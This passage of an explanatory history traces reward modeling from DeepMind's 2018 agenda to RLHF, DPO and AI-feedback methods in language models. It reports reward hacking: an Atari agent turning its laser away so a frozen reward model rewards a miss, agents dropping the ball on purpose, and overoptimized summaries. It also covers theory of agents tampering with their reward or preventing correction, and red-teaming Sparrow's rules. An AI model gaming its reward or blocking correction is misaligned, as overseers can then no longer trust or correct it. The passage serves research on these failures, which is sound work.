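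Chess would meet these requirements artificially. Researchers could pretend that no program can recognize checkmate and ask an amateur to do it. A helper agent might color threatened squares to make the position easier to judge, and the amateur's verdicts would train the agent that plays. Leike thought this would provide one data point and some experience with faulty labels, but wouldn't impress anyone, because machines already play chess well. He also believed that easier experiments could show how training copes with wrong labels. They probably could for a single step, but they wouldn't show whether errors shrink or grow as the tasks change from level to level.

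He gave no date for trying the recursion. He said a good time would be when his team was running out of tasks that people can judge directly, or when they found a feasible task that needed breaking down. The prototype he hoped to see within five years had no recursion. It would pair a reward model with model-based reinforcement learning, and researchers would use it to study side effects, reward tampering and resistance to being switched off.

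When the interviewer also asked where the method might fall short, Leike first named the reward-result gap. He considered mesa-optimizers (trained models that pursue goals of their own) an open question and wanted to see a demonstration of one arising unexpectedly. He also doubted that the method suits tasks that don't ultimately rest on hard facts, such as moral philosophy. People could judge whether an ethics book was original, interesting and intuitively sensible. But real progress might require readers to change their values, and Leike didn't know how anyone would judge whether the change was in the right direction.

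## 2018 to 2020: experiments in games and simulated worlds

In 2018 and 2019, DeepMind and its collaborators tested a single step of reward modeling on agents that played Atari games, arranged colored blocks and drove a simulated car. Two of these studies came before the agenda, which cites them as evidence. Two more papers followed in 2019, one experimental and one theoretical. In most of the experiments, the researchers knew the correct reward function but hid it from the agent, so they could measure how far off the learned one was.

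### Demonstrations plus comparisons

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to fix two weaknesses in the 2017 method of learning from comparisons. An untrained agent that presses buttons at random rarely does anything worth comparing. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time.

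To remedy this, an expert game tester recorded three to nine demonstration episodes of each of nine games. The agent first learned to imitate these and then trained on the learned reward while the comparisons continued. The largest schedule used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps of play, which is about nine hours of work at 750 an hour. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game's score, and in the rest, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning made them.

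The combination of demonstrations and human preferences beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games according to the abstract, and in all but Private Eye according to the results section. It exceeded human performance in Pong and Enduro. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where a player has to explore a lot before scoring.

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. This is relevant to the agenda's first challenge, the amount of feedback, but demonstrations require someone who can already do the task, and the agenda focused most on tasks that its users can't do.

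The results also give some support to the claim that developers can swap in a different agent. The 2017 team had used another reinforcement learning algorithm. With comparisons alone, its agent scored 10,000 in Beamrider and 0 in Enduro, while the new agent scored 3,000 in Beamrider and 1,600 in Enduro. Learning from comparisons still worked with the new agent, but the score in each game depended heavily on the algorithm.

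### How well the learned reward matched the score

Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the game's real score. If the two matched perfectly, all the points would lie on a straight line. The table describes how well they matched in each game and gives the average scores of agents trained on the learned reward (with the program as judge) and of agents trained on the real score.

| Game | Trained on learned reward | Trained on real reward | Match between learned reward and score |
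|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | good |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | bad with human judges |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | good with either judge, especially over long stretches |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | good over long stretches; human judges missed fine differences over short ones |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | good with the program, bad with human judges |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | bad with human judges |
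| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | poor; points are rare, so few comparisons are informative |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | good over long stretches; human judges missed fine differences over short ones |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | missed how much some achievements are worth |

The agents trained on the real reward had a large advantage because they received the score throughout, while the others learned from judgments that covered less than 1% of their play.

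Comparisons record which clip is better but not by how much. A judge who prefers the higher-scoring clip gives the same answer whether the clips are worth 10 and 11 points or 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if it happens to see clips with scores in between. In Seaquest, the reward model failed to learn how much more the agent should value bringing divers to the surface than shooting enemies, and the agent never learned to surface. This was partly because the researchers had replaced the breaks between episodes with a small penalty, and the agent gained more from the extra time for shooting than it lost from the penalty.

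Human judges produced clearly worse agents than the program did in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better ones only in Beamrider. They mislabeled 5% to 10% of the pairs, which did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. The bigger problem was that they tried to coach the agent. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but in Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game doesn't penalize, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. As a result, the learned reward sometimes favored dropping the ball, because the restart gave the agent an easy hit.

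This casts some doubt on Assumption 1, that people's intentions can be learned accurately enough. The reward model learned people's hints about how to play, and the agent that optimized those hints dropped the ball on purpose, which presumably nobody wanted. A mismatch with the game's score alone would not count against the assumption, since a person may want something different from what the game's designers wanted.

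### The frozen reward model

The agenda reproduces one more result from the Atari study as its example of reward gaming. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had trained alongside them, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

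Leike described the Hero exploit to the Future of Life Institute. In the game, a player earns points for shooting spiders with a laser. The agent stood very close to a spider, started to fire, and turned around so that the shot went the other way. The reward model rewarded the shot as if it were about to hit. Since the spider survived, the agent could do this again and again.

Hero is the most instructive case because its learned reward matched the score well. Leike and colleagues list it among the well-aligned games. But that match was measured on play by an agent that had trained together with the reward model. The new agent's training pushed it toward situations where the model was wrong, which could be rare in ordinary play. A developer who compared the reward model with the real score, as the agenda recommends, would probably have approved the model. Researchers later measured the same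 divergence in language models and called it overoptimization.

When the comparisons continued during training, the researchers found no persistent reward hacking. An annotator can mark down an exploit as soon as it becomes common in the agent's play. The score still dropped temporarily at times while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. The researchers concluded that feedback during training is effective against reward hacking in Atari games.

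The evidence supports that conclusion, but the conditions were favorable. In most runs the judge was a program that read the true score, so an agent couldn't fool it with behavior that only looked good. The human judges also had an easy task, since anyone can see a laser miss a spider. Online feedback depends on the judge recognizing the exploit, so the Atari result doesn't carry over to work that people can't judge.

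### Goals given as examples

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) tested the agenda's suggestion that users could state goals in language. Its agent moved colored blocks around a small grid to satisfy an instruction, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The researchers trained a reward model to distinguish correct end states, each paired with an instruction, from the states that the agent produced. The agent received a reward of 1 for any state that the model gave a probability above 50% of satisfying the instruction.

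This design labels every state the agent produces as incorrect, so it mislabels more states as the agent improves. The researchers therefore ranked the agent's states by the reward model's score and used only the bottom 25% as examples of failure. When they used more, the agent learned faster at first and then got worse.

On a task with 990 possible instructions, the agent succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on a programmed reward. The learned reward model worked just as well on instructions held out of training. It needed more than 100,000 examples to reach its best performance, and with 8,000 the success rate was about 60%.

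The researchers also tried a task for which they deliberately wrote no reward function. The agent had to arrange blocks into one of 36 kinds of pattern. People checked 200 of the final arrangements by hand and judged 58% of them correct. The agent succeeded in 92% of the episodes with four blocks but 24% of those with eight, where blocks of another color got in its way.

Another experiment tested the separation between learning what to do and learning how to do it. After training, the researchers made red squares immovable, and success on instructions that mentioned them fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward model and trained the policy further on its rewards, which raised success to 69.3%. The frozen reward model was useful here because only the physics had changed, and the same arrangements still counted as correct. The experiment doesn't show whether the policy would have found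 loopholes in the frozen model with longer training, as happened in Hero.

The instructions came from a small formal grammar, so the study is only a first step toward natural language. One version of the model processed them as plain strings of symbols, without access to the grammar, and still reached 97.5%.

### Feedback on behavior that hasn't happened

Online feedback corrects a mistake after the agent has made it, which is too late for the outcomes that the agenda calls unacceptable, such as a robot injuring someone. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and DeepMind, including Legg and Leike, worked on this problem in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). Their algorithm, ReQueST, combines two of the agenda's approaches, off-policy feedback and model-based reinforcement learning.

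The software first explores the environment with random actions and learns to predict the result of each action. It then uses these predictions to generate short sequences of behavior. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. Finally, an agent plans its actions using the learned environment model and the learned reward.

ReQueST looks for four kinds of invented behavior:

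- behavior on which the networks disagree most
- behavior with the highest predicted reward
- behavior with the lowest predicted reward
- behavior least like anything the user has already labeled

High predicted rewards reveal reward hacking before anyone deploys the agent, because the user sees what the reward model mistakes for success. Low predicted rewards supply examples of danger that ordinary play might never produce. For each kind, the software searches for the sequence $\tau$ that maximizes

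$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $J$ measures how well the sequence fits the desired kind of behavior, $p$ is its probability under the environment model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A low $\lambda$ allows informative but unrealistic sequences, and a high one keeps them close to what could really happen.

In one test, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap in training and near it in the final test. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods used labels only for behavior the agent had carried out. Their agents never encountered the trap in training and got caught in it 75% of the time when deployed.

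Because the researchers designed the task so that this would happen, the result shows that the method works as intended but not how often it would matter. The car-racing game is better evidence because training and testing started from the same conditions. ReQueST also outperformed the comparison methods there, mostly because those methods rarely collected examples of unsafe driving.

All the users in these experiments were programs that already knew the right labels, so the experiments couldn't test whether people would understand the generated videos. Leike and colleagues had worried that videos of unfamiliar situations might leave out important details or be incomprehensible to people. The results suggest that this worry is reasonable. Unrealistic sequences worked best in the trap task, where the user labeled only a position on a map. In car racing, where the user labeled images, the method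 worked best when every sequence was physically possible according to the environment model.

The safety claim also covers only the reward learning, because the random exploration before it may visit unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues respond that developers can reuse the environment model for many tasks, or build it from safe demonstrations and records of past failures.

### The early theory of reward tampering

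The experiments above concern reward gaming. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) instead examines when an agent would have a reason to interfere with the reward modeling algorithm, even if that algorithm is well designed.

"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" (2019) describes two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. It can change the reward function itself, by altering its code or the feedback that trains it, or it can corrupt the information the function receives about the world. The paper's running example is a grid where an agent pushes objects into a goal area, earning a point for each diamond and losing one for each rock. If users are still teaching the agent whether they want rocks or diamonds, it might get more reward by changing its reward function and avoiding correction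 than by fetching the right objects.

The researchers analyze such cases with causal influence diagrams, which are networks of arrows showing what can affect what. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause something if it can cause it and doing so raises the reward it observes. This requires a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through the thing in question, to a reward. Without such a path, the agent has no reason to influence that thing, however capable it is, but the presence of a path shows only that a reason is possible.

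In one design, the agent plans by using its current reward function to judge every possible future. A standard agent prefers futures in which its reward function has changed to give higher rewards, but this agent gains nothing from such a change. The agenda had already named this as an advantage of model-based reinforcement learning.

But the Atari results depended on people constantly correcting the reward model. An agent that judges everything by its current reward function could have a reason to prevent those corrections, and Everitt and colleagues count that as tampering too. So removing the incentive to rewrite the reward function isn't enough by itself for an agent that is still learning what its user wants.

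Everitt and colleagues claim that their design principles together remove both incentives to tamper, even for arbitrarily capable agents. This conclusion depends on the accuracy of their diagrams, which encode the designers' assumptions about what can affect what. In 2019 there was also little evidence to compare the theory with, because most examples of tampering were hypothetical. The researchers wrote that reinforcement learning agents at the time mostly lacked the ability to do serious tampering.

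The March 2021 revision of their paper cites work that had begun to close this gap, including REALab, which Ramana Kumar and colleagues built in 2020 to study tampering experimentally. It also notes that many proposals for learning the right reward function, including ReQueST, rely on feedback about hypothetical situations, sometimes called decoupled feedback. Asking about hypothetical situations could protect the feedback from tampering, because the user isn't judging what the agent is doing at that moment.

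### The step nobody tried

None of these studies used an agent trained by reward modeling to help a person judge another agent. ReQueST comes closest, because software chooses what the user looks at. But that software is a search procedure that picks sequences to improve the reward model, not to make a hard judgment easier. Leike also said in a December 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute that his team hadn't done much work on how errors accumulate.

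There was also no reason to try recursive reward modeling on these tasks, because a person can see unaided whether a car has left the road or a red circle is above a blue square. The tasks also had little practical value. Most already had a score, and a learned reward mainly showed that an agent could manage without it. For more useful work, Leike looked to what people do with a mouse and keyboard, which he described as a reinforcement learning problem with no clear reward function. He said much of the discussion at OpenAI and Ought was about fine-tuning language models. Unlike Atari, text offered useful tasks that have no score but that people can often judge by reading.

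## 2019 to 2026: the learned reward model in language models

In September 2019, ten months after DeepMind published its agenda, a team at OpenAI used reward modeling to train a language model. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues reported that developers used RLHF to train general chatbots, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude depended heavily on human-labeled data. The basic method changed little in those four years, but alternatives were already appearing for each of its parts, including the separately trained reward model at the center of DeepMind's proposal.

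### How a preference becomes a reward

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It fits the agenda's definition of a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They showed people four responses to the same prompt and asked for the best one. Offering four choices made better use of the time each person spent reading the prompt. In early trials they had also asked for absolute scores, but people struggled to score consistently.

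Their reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that output a single number for a whole response instead of predicting the next token. It therefore already encoded a lot about language before it was trained on human judgments.

Later projects mostly compared responses in pairs. The reward model then trains to reduce this loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

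Here $r_w$ is the score of the response the person preferred and $r_l$ is the score of the other. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that the person would make this choice. This is the formula the 2017 team applied to video clips, written in terms of the difference.

If the reward model scores one summary 1.5 and another 0.5, the gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. The loss is 0.31 if the person does prefer it and 1.31 if the person prefers the second. With a gap of 3, the two losses would be 0.05 and 3.05, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss. Only the gap affects the loss, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. OpenAI's later projects therefore shifted the scores so that responses written by people averaged zero.

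A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy to raise the score. Ziegler and colleagues expected that without any limit this would produce incoherent text, so they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made a response 100 times as likely, and the response scores 2.0. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the policy receives 1.54 with $\beta = 0.1$ and −0.3 with $\beta = 0.5$. The second value is less than the policy would get for an average response whose probability had not changed.

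Researchers call this the KL penalty, because on average it equals $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Ziegler and colleagues took it from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others. It keeps the policy's writing varied and close to the kind of text the reward model has learned to judge. The agenda listed the problem of straying from such text among its five challenges, under the name feedback distribution, but the penalty isn't one of its ten approaches.

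### From copied summaries to InstructGPT

The first tasks concerned style. GPT-2 continued excerpts from books, and people picked the happiest or most vividly descriptive continuation. People preferred a model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original 88% of the time for happy text and 86% for descriptive text. Using 10,000 or 20,000 choices instead made little difference. Another model was trained on the output of a program that recognizes positive product reviews, and people preferred the happy-text model to it by 77% to 23%. So a reward learned from a fairly small number of human judgments could work better than an automatic substitute.

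Summarization was harder. After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases, but they liked its summaries slightly less than those of a simple program that returned the first three sentences of the source. Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries.

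Ziegler and colleagues had told the labelers to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but hadn't mentioned copying. They suspected that some labelers just checked whether a sentence came from the source, because that was quick. On the Reddit task, the researchers agreed with the labelers only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, though they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time. As in the Atari games, the training fit judgments that didn't match what the researchers wanted.

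Ziegler and colleagues also had trouble with online feedback, which the agenda had singled out as important. On summaries, continuing to collect labels during training gave better results than labeling only the original model's output, although some of the gap may have been noise. For style, it made no difference. Collecting labels while training the reward model and the policy made the software complicated and hard to debug. By the time the team noticed a careless labeler, that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. They recommended working in batches, in which the team collects labels, trains the reward model, freezes it, trains the policy, and then collects more labels.

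In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues followed this advice. They also trained the labelers carefully and answered their questions in a shared chat room. When comparing pairs of summaries, labelers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

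People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, reached 43%. Some of the advantage came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The models also summarized news articles well without any training on news.

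Stiennon and colleagues also compared their reward model with ROUGE, which scores a summary by how many words it shares with one written by a person. Choosing summaries by ROUGE improved them less than choosing them by the reward model, and the improvement ended sooner. Leike and colleagues had already warned that BLEU, a similar score for translations, was a poor stand-in for quality and led to degenerate results when researchers optimized it directly. When Stiennon's team optimized too strongly against an early version of their reward model, the summaries got worse, a problem that later work on overoptimization examined in detail.

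Reinforcement learning for the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days on one graphics chip, and the labelers spent thousands of hours on comparisons. Because of the cost, the researchers couldn't collect an equal amount of carefully written summaries and train a model on those. So the experiment shows that training on comparisons worked much better than training on the Reddit users' own summaries, but not that comparing was a better use of the labelers' time than writing.

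Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from one task to almost anything a customer might type. Their InstructGPT models started from GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters. Most prompts came from customers who were trying out an earlier version. The team had about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

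1. Contractors wrote good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. This used about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each reading of a prompt yielded many comparisons.
3. The model from step 1 trained on the reward model's scores, with the KL penalty. This used about 31,000 prompts and no new labels.

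All the reward models had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. Larger ones took more computing time and were sometimes unstable in training.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt that helped it follow instructions. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked the model to be respectful, but the researchers found no improvement on tests of bias.

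Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some public tests of language ability. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into step 3. InstructGPT came close to meeting the agenda's requirement that alignment be economical, at least for tasks that contractors could judge.

InstructGPT, however, departed from the agenda's setup of one agent and one user. The people who judged the responses hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. Trained contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. Reward models predicted contractors' choices with 72% accuracy when they had trained on those contractors' labels, and 70% otherwise. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

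### Sparrow, DeepMind's own version

In September 2022, DeepMind published *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022), which describes Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Sparrow used a language model with 70 billion parameters and could search the web and show the passage that supported its answer. The researchers wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice, instead of relying on one overall judgment of quality.

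In one feedback task, people read several possible replies and picked the best. In another, they received one rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then said whether they had succeeded. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of data. The first predicted how much people would like a reply. The second read a dialogue and the text of a rule, and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken the rule. In reinforcement learning, the reward combined the preference score, the average rule score, and automatic checks that a reply was valid and concise.

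Training on the preference reward alone made people like the replies more but also made Sparrow break more rules. With both the preference and rule rewards, the best version broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where people tried to make it do so. When it answered a factual question with evidence, people judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time.

Sparrow's rules divide up the evaluation, as the agenda's recursion does, but researchers divided it instead of agents. Sparrow improved on most rules but not on the ones about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. The team had collected less data on those rules, partly to protect the labelers. They also noted that many of the people who picked the best reply had never worked on the rules and might have unknowingly rewarded replies that broke them. So even the complete list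 of criteria that the agenda asked for wouldn't have been enough if people had judged some criteria much less often than others.

The separate reward models also had to fit in the computers' memory alongside the policy, the starting model and a network that estimates future reward. Glaese and colleagues made them all fit by having the models share their first 64 layers and training only the last 16 of each.

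### Preferences without a separate reward model

RLHF is complex because it requires training two or more large models and running reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can instead train the policy directly on the comparisons. The method, usually called DPO, makes the same assumptions about human choices as RLHF and uses the same KL penalty.

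The derivation begins with a known result about the policy that earns the most reward after the penalty. For a reward $r$, that policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the probability of each response under the starting model by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Ziegler and colleagues had already used this formula in 2019 to check how close their policies came to the best possible one on a test task.

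Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The obstacle is $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every response that the model could possibly write. But a prediction about which of two responses a person will prefer needs only the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ is the same for both and disappears from the difference. Putting the result into the pairwise loss gives a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model:

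$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response $y_w$ and halved that of the rejected response $y_l$. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives an 80% probability that the person chooses $y_w$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same change gives only 53%, so the policy has to move further from its starting point to fit the same choices. Training gives more weight to the pairs that the policy currently gets wrong. When the researchers removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

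In the original experiments, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF did. It equaled or beat RLHF on summaries and on single replies in a dialogue, without reinforcement learning and with much less tuning. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the results didn't show whether DPO would work at the size of GPT-3. By March 2025, DPO had attracted enough follow-up work to warrant *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train.

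The subtitle of the 2023 paper calls a language model "secretly a reward model", and mathematically that's right, because a developer can compute a score for any response from the trained policy and the starting model. But the equivalence concerns the ideal policy. During training, RLHF has the policy write new responses and scores each of them, while DPO learns only from responses already in the dataset. If the policy starts to write in a way that the comparisons didn't cover, a separate reward model can at least score those responses, though the scores may be wrong.

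### Judgments from models, rules and programs

Other researchers kept the training loop but had an AI model do some of the supervising. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a team at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. People wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model used it to supervise the training. The team says the method improves on RLHF and "partially replaces" it. They wanted to test whether AI could help supervise AI, train an assistant that explains its objections to harmful requests instead of dodging them, make its principles visible, and avoid collecting new labels whenever they changed the goal.

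This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Rafailov and colleagues describe the human contribution to it as a text rubric, which a language model follows when it produces the preference data. The reward model can still be trained on pairs with the same loss, and only the source of the choices changes. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) includes a sample prompt in which the model must choose between two possible responses to a conversation by a single principle, "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives".

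A language model that follows such instructions can also serve as the judge during reinforcement learning, with no reward model trained for the purpose. A developer writes a rubric, a list of things a good response should do, and the judge marks the response on each. Sparrow's rule model was close to this in 2022. It took a rule in plain English and answered yes or no, although Glaese and colleagues first trained it on human ratings. With a rubric, a developer can change the goal by editing a sentence, which was one of the Anthropic team's aims, but the result depends on how the judge interprets that sentence. The reward model in RLHF learns what people mean by a good summary from their choices, while a judge without such training relies on what it has already learned about the words in the rubric.

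For some tasks, an ordinary program can compute a verifiable reward by checking, for example, whether the final answer to a math problem is correct or whether software passes its tests. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek drew wide attention to this approach in January 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason at length. Its reinforcement learning relied mainly on problems with checkable answers.

Language model training had included small automatic checks from the beginning. Ziegler's team gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation that didn't end a sentence in the right place, and Sparrow's reward included a term for concise replies. With verifiable rewards, the check is the main objective, so developers already have a score, as with the Atari games. The agenda was about tasks without a score, and most customer requests in the InstructGPT project were of that kind. About 57% were for open-ended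 writing and brainstorming, while about 18% were for classification and question answering, which are easier to check automatically.

A verifiable reward removes the need for a learned one on tasks with a reliable check, but it doesn't show that people were wrong to want a learned one. Even a reliable check can cover less than the user wants. For example, software can pass its tests and still be badly written. Agents can also exploit automatic checks and AI judges, just as they can exploit a learned reward.

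### The four advantages in practice

In 2018, Leike and colleagues gave four reasons for keeping the reward model separate from the policy. Experience with language models supports some of them better than others.

In the 2019 experiments, the policy trained on 2 million responses while people supplied between 5,000 and 60,000 labels, so the reward model saved a lot of work. The saving was much smaller with InstructGPT. In the essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike estimated that it used about 50,000 comparisons for about 300,000 responses, and remarked that people could have labeled every response by hand. DPO then showed that a policy could learn directly from a limited set of comparisons. The agenda's argument that a reward model reduces the need for human feedback is strong for an Atari agent that starts from nothing, but much weaker for a language model that can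 already write.

The agenda's idea of diagnosing the reward model separately from the policy worked well inside the companies. Stiennon's team tested the reward model with summaries in which they had swapped the roles of the people described, and it scored the correct summary higher 97% of the time. They also asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, other people chose the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model only 63%. This revealed a bias toward length, which a developer could find without looking at a policy. Outsiders had fewer chances to run such tests. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, even though the finished chatbots received a lot of scrutiny.

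With DPO, a developer can still calculate the implied score, but the score and the behavior come from the same network and change together. So nobody can correct the score before it affects the behavior.

**Interchangeable agents.** Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of one size for policies of three sizes. Sparrow's reward models provided the reward in training and could also choose the best of eight replies during a conversation, which also improved versions that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Both are examples of the flexibility that the agenda promised. However, a new Atari agent exploited a frozen reward model in an experiment, which suggests caution about reusing an old reward model for a stronger policy.

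Every version of the method kept the advantage that users don't have to do credit assignment. A person compares two whole responses, and the training algorithm works out which of the hundreds of tokens to make more likely. In the summary experiments, labelers preferred the trained models' summaries to the examples the models had started from, which Reddit users had written for their own posts. Beating those examples isn't evidence of superhuman skill, but it does show that people can train a model past its human examples by recognizing better work. The advantage comes from judging results instead of demonstrating behavior, so DPO, which learns from the same comparisons without a separate reward model, has it too.

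### Which ideas came from the 2018 paper

Lambert and colleagues trace the use of RLHF with language models to the 2018 agenda. In the papers that introduced this use, however, OpenAI's researchers cited the agenda mostly for its goals and named other work as the origin of their method.

| OpenAI paper | Reason for citing the 2018 agenda | Stated origins of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | agents will need language to help people supervise them (cited together with debate and amplification) | the 2017 preference paper; the KL penalty from Jaques and others |
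| Stiennon and colleagues | the general idea of learning a reward | Ziegler and colleagues, and a similar project by Florian Böhm and others |
| Ouyang and colleagues | the goal that a model should act in accordance with the user's intentions | the 2017 preference paper, Ziegler and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues |

The essential training loop was already complete in the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They wrote that they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and others in 2012 and 2014, and presented their contribution as scaling it up to deep reinforcement learning. The formula that connects scores with choices goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Stiennon and colleagues noted that search engines had used similar methods to rank results.

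The overlap in authorship suggests the same line of descent. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, three of the 2017 paper's six authors, also co-wrote the 2019 paper on GPT-2. They had worked on the 2017 experiments at OpenAI and didn't need DeepMind's agenda to learn about the method. Leike, the agenda's first author, later joined OpenAI and was one of the two team leads for InstructGPT, whose paper defines its goal in the 2018 agenda's terms. The agenda's influence is more direct here, though it's hard to separate from Leike's own.

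Leike's own account also begins in 2017. He wrote in his essay that he had thought it reasonably likely the method wouldn't work, and that Amodei's intuitions about tuning were important for getting it to work on Atari. He called the 2020 summarization work the first convincing proof that RLHF works on language models and that a model can learn fuzzy goals. He also acknowledged that the route was unexpected, because a few years earlier the path to very capable AI had seemed to lead through agents trained from scratch in games, which would know little about what people want. The 2018 agenda reflects this expectation, since it frames its proposal around deep reinforcement learning agents and treats natural language mainly as a way for users to communicate with them.

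OpenAI's work on language models added most of what turned the method into a product. Its researchers started both the policy and the reward model from a large language model, applied the KL penalty, replaced continuous feedback with batches, and learned to select and train labelers. DeepMind adopted much the same approach in Sparrow, four years after the agenda. Glaese and colleagues, who built Sparrow, compare their work most closely with Anthropic's and mention debate as a possible future way to help people judge a chatbot's replies.

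Language models bore out one suggestion in the agenda. Leike and colleagues wrote that alignment might be easier for agents that had already learned a broad range of real tasks, because these agents might have picked up concepts close to what users want. People would then need to give much less feedback than if they had to teach those concepts from nothing. Leike later made almost the same observation about language models, saying that they come "preloaded" with knowledge of human preferences and values. The suggestion is also consistent with the 5,000 choices that were enough to change GPT-2's style. But the agenda raised it only as a possibility, and also raised the opposite one, that machines would learn so differently from people that even a large amount of labeled data might not be enough.

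## 2021 to 2024: giving human judges AI assistance

In the early language model experiments, a labeler could usually judge the work by reading a page or two. Leike and colleagues designed recursive reward modeling for work that people can't judge that way. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic ran five experiments that came close to recursive reward modeling. Leike co-authored the four OpenAI papers.

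### Summarizing books in stages

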